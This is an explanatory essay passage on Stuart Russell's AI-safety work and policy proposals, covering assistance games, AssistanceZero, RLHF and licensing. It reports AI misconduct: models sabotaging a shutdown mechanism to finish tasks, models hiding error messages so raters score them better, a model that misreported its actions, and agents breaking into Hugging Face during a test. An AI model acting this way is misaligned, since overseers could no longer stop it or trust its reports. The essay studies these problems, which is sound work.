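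If the assistant could tell her which code it has, she could run the code only when it suits her system, for an average payoff of 2, and the assistant could always defer. But Garber and colleagues proved that a limited ability to communicate can make the assistant defer less. They constructed games in which adding one more possible message changes the best strategy from always deferring to almost never deferring. Giving the human more information can also reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if she can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, it runs one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

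Two extreme cases are simpler. The machine can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. The second result resembles Yudkowsky's objection, because a machine that has learned people's preferences and also sees more of the world gains nothing by asking them.

The machine bypasses the woman only when doing so is better for her on average, but Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. She might accept a slightly lower average payoff in return for being asked. Their examples are deliberately simple and do not show how often such situations arise in practice.

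### Whether anyone can compute the answer

To play an assistance game well, a machine has to plan ahead while considering every goal the person might have. Until recently, researchers had done this only in toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell also co-authored, addresses a much larger problem in an environment based on Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. Both can place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 space, and they share a reward of 1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one. There are more than 10^400 possible houses.

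The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns by trial and error. The assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little. The researchers warned that this change could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next moves, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. The method extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess. Working with a simulated builder, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158. The best PPO assistant built 7% and reduced the builder's actions to 191.

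The choice of simulated builder also affected how good the assistant was. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. Simulated builders that only maximised reward worked much faster than these people and predicted their moves badly. Builders trained only to imitate the people predicted their moves well but worked too slowly, because small errors accumulated. Builders that combined imitation with planning behaved most like the people and generally produced the best assistants.

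They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained more like a chatbot. That assistant learned first from simulated building sessions and then from recordings of an expert helper. In tests with a simulated builder, it built about 3% of the house and saved the builder four or five actions, while AssistanceZero built 26% and saved about 65. Human participants also built the same house five times each, once for practice and then alone and with three different helpers in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the chatbot-style assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and a human expert 4.0. Participants were impressed that when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero broke the other wrong ones.

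This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems. It is weaker evidence that they beat the way companies train chatbots, because Laidlaw and colleagues left the stage that learns from human ratings out of the comparison. They thought people would struggle to rate single moves, such as a step to the left. They had complete plans for the training houses, so they could score every block, but nobody has such a plan for human preferences in general. The game had no off switch, so it did not test whether the assistant would let people stop it.

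Two papers from July 2026 give mathematical results on the same difficulty. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, again including Russell, studied a human and an assistant who play many rounds. In each round the human acts on a private preference, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both see the reward. With just ten preferences, ten human actions and ten responses, there are 10^20 pairs of strategies. The researchers found efficient algorithms that in the long run earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned.

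They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This is because the assistant's strategy works like a menu, in which each human action brings a particular response. A new item helps only with preferences that the existing items serve badly, so each addition tends to be worth less than the last, and finding the best menu is very hard. The limit applies to the worst case, and particular games may be easier. The model also makes the assistant's task easier by showing it the true reward after every round, whereas a real assistant usually has to guess whether it has helped.

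In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identified games that are much easier. In their example, Harriet and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Harriet wants A, but the robot thinks there is only a 20% chance of that. She puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted A would always do this, and someone who wanted B and ignored the robot would do it half the time. The robot therefore raises its estimate for A to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, and completes B. It would also have completed B if Harriet had put her block on top, so no move gets her A.

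The problem disappears if the robot assumes that Harriet chose her move to inform it. Putting the block on top would have clearly signaled B, so putting it at the side must mean A. Unlike her signal about paperclips and staples, this one doesn't set her back, because she had to place a block there anyway. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that when every goal has its own signal that doesn't set the human back, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible play for the whole game. But the robot approaches certainty only as the human approaches perfect rationality, so a careless Harriet could still mislead it. They checked the method on the block example without human players.

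### Whether people and language models fit the theory

Most of these models give the human a fixed and complete ranking of outcomes. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that people have no such ranking. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, a machine that tries to estimate someone's utility function is estimating something that does not exist. Spizzirri mainly objects to specifications that people can no longer revise. Russell's machines keep revising their estimates of the utility function, but they never revise the assumption that one exists.

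Incomparable values can also weaken deference. Someone who cannot rank a job abroad against a job near her parents may choose differently on different days if a machine makes her pick one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that she will then look irrational to a machine built to expect a complete ranking, which gives it less reason to defer to her. They propose letting the machine represent incomplete preferences, so that it doesn't mistake a hard choice for an error. This seems reasonable and keeps most of Russell's framework.

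Changing preferences are harder to deal with. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences vary from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed beforehand, so the assistant could not influence them. They proved that learning faces fundamental limits if preferences can respond to earlier rounds. In a 2024 paper, Micah Carroll, Russell and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. Every definition either made a machine too cautious or allowed it to influence people in unwanted ways, as recommender systems are feared to do. Different people's preferences also conflict. In *Human Compatible*, Russell favours giving everyone's preferences equal weight, but acknowledges the old difficulty of comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

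A more practical objection is that companies don't build AI this way. They train a language model to predict human writing and then adjust it, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it towards outputs people rate highly. Training searches for any program that scores well. Designers don't write down a prior over human preferences or choose how the program represents goals or uncertainty. Some researchers who admire assistance games have set them aside for this reason.

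Russell takes this as a criticism of the training methods. In talks since 2023, he has argued that a system trained to imitate people may acquire human goals and pursue them for itself, like the robot that watches someone make coffee and learns to want coffee. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF rewards a model for fooling its raters, and that rating one reply at a time discourages the model from asking what the user meant. The score learned in RLHF also usually hides uncertainty. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon proved that when humans are fallible, a machine will reliably defer only if it represents its uncertainty about what they want.

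*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024), which Russell co-authored, examines what RLHF does when raters see only part of a model's work. In one example, a model installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose a rater scores a visible failure at −4, a hidden failure at −6 and no attempt at 0. If the log is empty and she thinks the model hid a failure with probability *p*, she scores it at −6*p*. Hiding the failure therefore earns a better score than showing it whenever *p* is below two thirds.

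Lang and colleagues proved that when such ratings favour a worse policy over the best one, the worse policy makes its work look better than it is, wastes effort on showing that the work is good (for instance by producing long logs that nobody wants), or does both. In four simulated cases, they told the learning algorithm what the rater could see. This produced the best behaviour in three cases, though in one of them only by luck. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information to identify what the rater wanted. Unequal information causes a related problem in assistance games, as the file-deletion example shows.

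Defenders of current training can point to its results. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. Companies have since added written principles, tasks with checkable answers and AI assistance for raters. Language models also start with a great deal of information about what people value, drawn from text, and companies can test a model and discard it if it behaves badly, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But testing is only a partial answer, because Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the recklessness that its models later showed in security exercises.

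Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that language models could be trained through assistance games. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would exchange messages with it, and another model, given the task, would judge the result. For programming, hidden tests would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user had not noticed. This training would reward the assistant for asking questions, but it would move much of the difficulty to the judge, which would have to recognise a good outcome.

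Current models do not reliably accept being switched off. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments in which Jeremy Schlatter and others gave models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next task would lead to their being shut down. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and normally takes priority.

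Benavoli and colleagues propose that a shutdown instruction should outrank every other goal, so that no amount of success at a task could justify ignoring it. Like Carey's verified component, this would make shutdown depend less on what the machine believes about people. They concede that such a priority would be hard for a machine to learn from examples of human preferences.

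## What Russell asks of governments and AI companies

Russell doubts that AI companies will make their systems safe unless governments force them to. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he explains that investors would fire any chief executive who held back a system until someone had solved the control problem. He told NDTV that one executive regards a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would make governments regulate. Nobody can check that private remark, but Russell notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said they want to stop if everyone else does.

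### Autonomous weapons

Russell's longest campaign is against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each one. He argues that they will become weapons of mass destruction because they need no operators. A handful of people could launch a million self-guiding drones, while an army needs a million soldiers to fire a million rifles. Such drones would need no rare materials, and their owners could choose victims by age, sex or ethnicity.

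In July 2015 Russell and thousands of other AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They predicted that autonomous weapons would become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow, cheap enough for any army to buy, and would soon be sold to terrorists. Two years later Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about palm-sized drones that carry explosive charges. The journalist Danny Fortson describes how the drones hunt down student protesters and members of Congress. At the end of the film, Russell tells viewers that the technology already exists in separate pieces.

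Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, agreed that someone could build such a drone but rejected the rest of the story. He saw no sign that governments planned to mass-produce drones for killing civilians. He expected defences such as nets and jammers to improve along with the drones, and doubted that terrorists could obtain military weapons in such numbers. Russell and three colleagues replied that states would have good military reasons to make small drones in bulk, that armies' weapons often end up with other groups, and that the proposed defences would not protect ordinary people. They argued that a treaty could still help by preventing large-scale manufacture, as the ban on chemical weapons does.

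Evidence from the war in Ukraine has since supported both sides of the argument. Ukraine bought about 1.5 million drones in 2024, so governments do mass-produce small lethal drones when they need them. People still pilot most of these, although some steer themselves over the last stretch when jamming cuts the radio link. Both armies also hang nets over roads, as Scharre would have expected. No terrorist group has attacked a city with a large autonomous swarm.

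Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that covers arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks require consensus, so a single military power can block a ban. In December 2024, 166 countries in the UN General Assembly voted for further talks and three voted against, including Russia. The United States joined the opponents a year later. The expert group had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a treaty by the end of that year, but no treaty on autonomous weapons is in force.

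By 2023 Russell thought a general ban would be politically difficult, and he suggested starting with a promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control such decisions.

### The Senate testimony

Russell gave his fullest list of demands to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. His written evidence, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), starts from the rule for aircraft, medicines and nuclear power that the provider must show a product meets safety criteria before selling it. "If that's not possible, so be it," he writes. He says sandwiches face far more regulations than AI does.

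He also acknowledges a serious gap. Nobody knows how to write a criterion that would exclude only the AI systems that could threaten human survival. His proposals are therefore minimum requirements, and he does not claim that a system that met them would be safe:

- Companies would need a licence and would have to register their hardware, their software and possibly their largest training runs.
- Independent researchers would get access to systems that reach large numbers of people, so that they could test whether the systems manipulate users.
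- Everyone would have an absolute right to know whether they were dealing with a person or a machine. Companies would have to label machine-generated content, and nobody could depict real people in invented events except as honest satire.
- No algorithm could decide to kill a human being. In the simplest version, a computer could not control any device designed to injure people, which would rule out an armed security camera on a front door.
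- A company would have to withdraw a system immediately, and might pay a fine, if the system copied itself, broke into other computers, gave guidance on biological weapons or defamed a real person.
- Every provider would need a proven way to shut down a system and all its copies, and would have to use it if, for example, the system began to replicate.
- A new federal agency would write the rules and keep them current. European legislators had to add a whole section on language models to their AI Act because they had not foreseen them in the first draft.
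- An international body would coordinate national rules, perhaps on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Russell calls the forbidden behaviours red lines, and Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted governments around the world to adopt them. A regulator can check whether a system has crossed a red line without settling what "safe" means in general. Russell also expects red lines to have an indirect benefit. To promise that its system will never copy itself, a company would have to understand and control the system much better than companies do now. He did not ask the Senate to require assistance games, because he thought the technology was too immature to be made mandatory.

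Some of the red lines are stricter than they look. Taken literally, the rule on defamation would have removed ChatGPT from the market in 2023. Russell cites cases in which ChatGPT invented crimes by real people, such as a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor.

The rules may be too narrow in another respect. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 crossed one of Russell's red lines, but did so during a test, so a rule about what companies may sell would not have prevented the break-in. The requirement to register training runs and the duty to shut systems down come closer to covering such a case, because a government could apply both inside a laboratory.

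### An acceptable risk of extinction

Russell thinks governments should also set a maximum risk for each kind of harm. They might tolerate an occasional chatbot that passes for a person, but human extinction calls for a much lower limit. In an interview reported by Whitworth (2025) in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell put the acceptable risk of extinction between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. For comparison, he gave one in ten million a year as the standard for a nuclear meltdown.

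That nuclear figure is much stricter than the targets that regulators commonly use.

| Event | Probability per year |
|---|---|
| Human extinction through AI, Russell's limit | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |
| Nuclear meltdown, Russell's figure | 1 in 10 million |
| Severe core damage, international target for new reactors | 1 in 100,000 per reactor |
| Severe core damage, international target for older reactors | 1 in 10,000 per reactor |
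| Core meltdowns so far | about 1 in 4,000 per reactor |

The last row is based on Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima, over roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. Manufacturers' calculations for the newest designs are closer to Russell's number. Westinghouse estimates about one in two million for its AP1000 reactor.

The error weakens the comparison more than the argument, because extinction is so much worse than a meltdown that it deserves a far stricter limit whichever figure is used. InternetUA reports that Russell contrasts his limit with the one in ten or one in five chance that some AI executives estimate. Those estimates are not annual rates, but a 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, a million times his limit.

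Showing that any system meets the limit is harder. Testing cannot show it, because even if failures were independent, engineers would need about 300 million system-years without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100 million. Nuclear engineers avoid the need for such long tests by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts whose behaviour they understand, but nobody can divide a large neural network into parts like that. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell acknowledged a related difficulty, that safety is fairly easy to define for an aircraft but hard to define for AI.

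### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, outlines three components of the evidence that such a standard would need. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification in that world model, or that the probability of a violation stays below some bound.

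In an insulin pump, for example, the world model would be a set of equations for how insulin changes blood sugar, with a range of values to cover different patients. The specification would require blood sugar to stay above a dangerous level. A neural network could choose the doses, and a small, separate program could block any dose outside a range that engineers had proved safe. The engineers would have to verify only that program, not the network.

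This partly answers the sound objection that nobody can prove much about large neural networks. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that even for a common, simple type of network, checking whether it satisfies a given property is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Russell told the Senate that the internal workings of such networks are largely impossible to understand.

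Separate safeguards do not solve the problem with the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof applies only to a mathematical model, and that nobody has models of biology or human society accurate enough to support strong guarantees. Researchers have good equations for insulin, but none that predict what strangers will do after a language model emails them.

Another problem for guaranteed safe AI is that someone has to write the safety specification, and Russell himself holds that nobody can write down everything people care about. A narrow rule, such as one against self-replication, avoids most of this difficulty, but a specification that excluded every route to human extinction would not. Guaranteed safe AI therefore looks more promising for enforcing red lines than for meeting Russell's numerical limit.

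Russell argues that a company that cannot prove its system is safe should not release it. His position is consistent, but it could keep the most capable systems off the market for many years. People who expect great benefits from those systems, or who think the danger is small, have little reason to accept this rule.

### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Critics of licensing, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, have argued that heavy regulation would help large AI companies by keeping out smaller competitors and open-source projects. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, the Chatham House analyst Krasodomski (2026) takes the companies' warnings seriously but opposes using them as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories.

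In his Senate evidence, Russell replied that licences need not be onerous. A new American restaurant needs about ten permits, yet about 50,000 open every year. That addresses paperwork, but the main expense would be proving that a system is safe, which a large company could afford more easily. A better reply is that the standard would apply first to the most capable systems, which the largest companies build. If those companies could not meet the standard either, they would gain little from it, except perhaps protection for models they had already released.

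### Open letters and OpenAI

Russell also pressed companies directly. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories paused, and Elon Musk, who had also signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

In June 2024 Russell, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The employees asked companies to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risks, to provide an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI had recently told former staff that it would not enforce such contracts. In 2025 California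 passed a law that protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large AI developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

Russell also opposed OpenAI's plan to free its business from the control of its founding non-profit. In April 2025 he signed a public letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May the company announced that the non-profit would stay in control. After the restructuring was completed that October, the non-profit held about 26% of the new public benefit corporation and kept the power to appoint its directors. The non-profit's safety committee could also halt releases. The opponents had preserved the non-profit's formal control, but investors' profits were no longer capped.

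The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 130,000 people signed it. Russell told Handelsblatt that the statement simply set those two conditions for AI that matches or exceeds people. The statement did not slow the companies. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that an outside group had found Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

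### Grading the companies

Russell is also one of the experts who grade companies for the institute's AI Safety Index. The reviewers use public documents and companies' survey answers. *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, lists the six areas they assess as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

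Of the nine companies in the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic did best with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades measure a company's policies and openness as well as its technical work, so they do not show that any particular model is safe. The reviewers considered evidence only up to 3 June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI and organised two of the letters that Russell signed, so it is not neutral.

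Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development. Russell commented in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that companies now planned to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. The index's reviewers also noted that the same four companies had gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, a setback for Russell's older campaign.

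### Certification or a slower race

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that compared AI development to a Formula 1 race in which a safety car slows the field without stopping it. According to InternetUA, he proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and that leading companies in democracies adopt common standards, possibly with government regulation. Democracies would then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Musk, Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft supported him.

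Russell rejected the comparison in the *Guardian*. An airline may fly a new aircraft only after the manufacturer has finished testing it and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He likened Amodei's plan to Boeing releasing a new aircraft every year and hoping for enough time to finish testing. But he agreed with Amodei that models above a given level of capability should have safety certificates.

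Amodei and Russell differ mainly over what should happen when safety work falls behind. Amodei would give researchers more time, while Russell would keep the system off the market until the work was done. Russell would also leave the decision to the government, which would answer an objection Karpf raises in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf distrusts self-regulation by an industry in which Amodei's own company is ahead and preparing to sell shares.

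Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less lazy but did not reliably stay within the limits of its task and its permissions. InternetUA reports that Russell responded in October by again calling for compulsory government certification. The cancellation shows that a company will sometimes withhold a model that fails its tests. But OpenAI, unlike an aircraft manufacturer, was able to choose the tests, set the pass mark and judge the result itself.

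### Open-weight models and locks in chips

Certification would do little about models that are already in circulation. Developers of open-weight models publish the numerical parameters, so anyone can download a model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. In November 2026 Russell told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that within a year such models could pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports that he was thinking particularly of biological weapons. He suggested that manufacturers build computer chips with a lock that users could not remove. He also wanted AI agents to have a cryptographic shutdown code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself.

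The idea of a lock goes back to Russell's Senate testimony. He thought policing the spread of software was essentially impossible, but only a few manufacturers can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. At first, a chip might run only programs with a digital signature from an approved producer, much as web browsers check signatures now. Later, each program would carry its own proof of safety for the chip to check. This method, known as proof-carrying code, relies on the fact that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

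Both stages have weaknesses. A signature identifies a program's producer but does not show that the program is safe, and whoever approved the producers would have great power over everyone's computers. Proof-carrying code needs no such authority, but programmers have used it for narrow properties, such as whether a program stays within its assigned memory. Nobody knows how to prove that a language model will not help someone make a pathogen. Existing chips would also keep working without locks. Russell conceded that the change would be a huge task for governments, industry and users.

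### The American alternative

Donald Trump's administration has chosen a system that is, formally, much lighter. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request before releasing it publicly on 9 July.

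American officials can therefore delay or block a model, which is part of what Russell wants. But the burden of proof falls on the officials, who look for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity. If they do not intervene, the company may release its model. Russell would make the company show that its model met safety criteria set in advance. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, so outsiders could not tell what a model had to do to pass. Trump is unlikely to move towards Russell's position soon. He has dismissed fears of extinction as fake, according to InternetUA, and argues that legal restrictions would help China.
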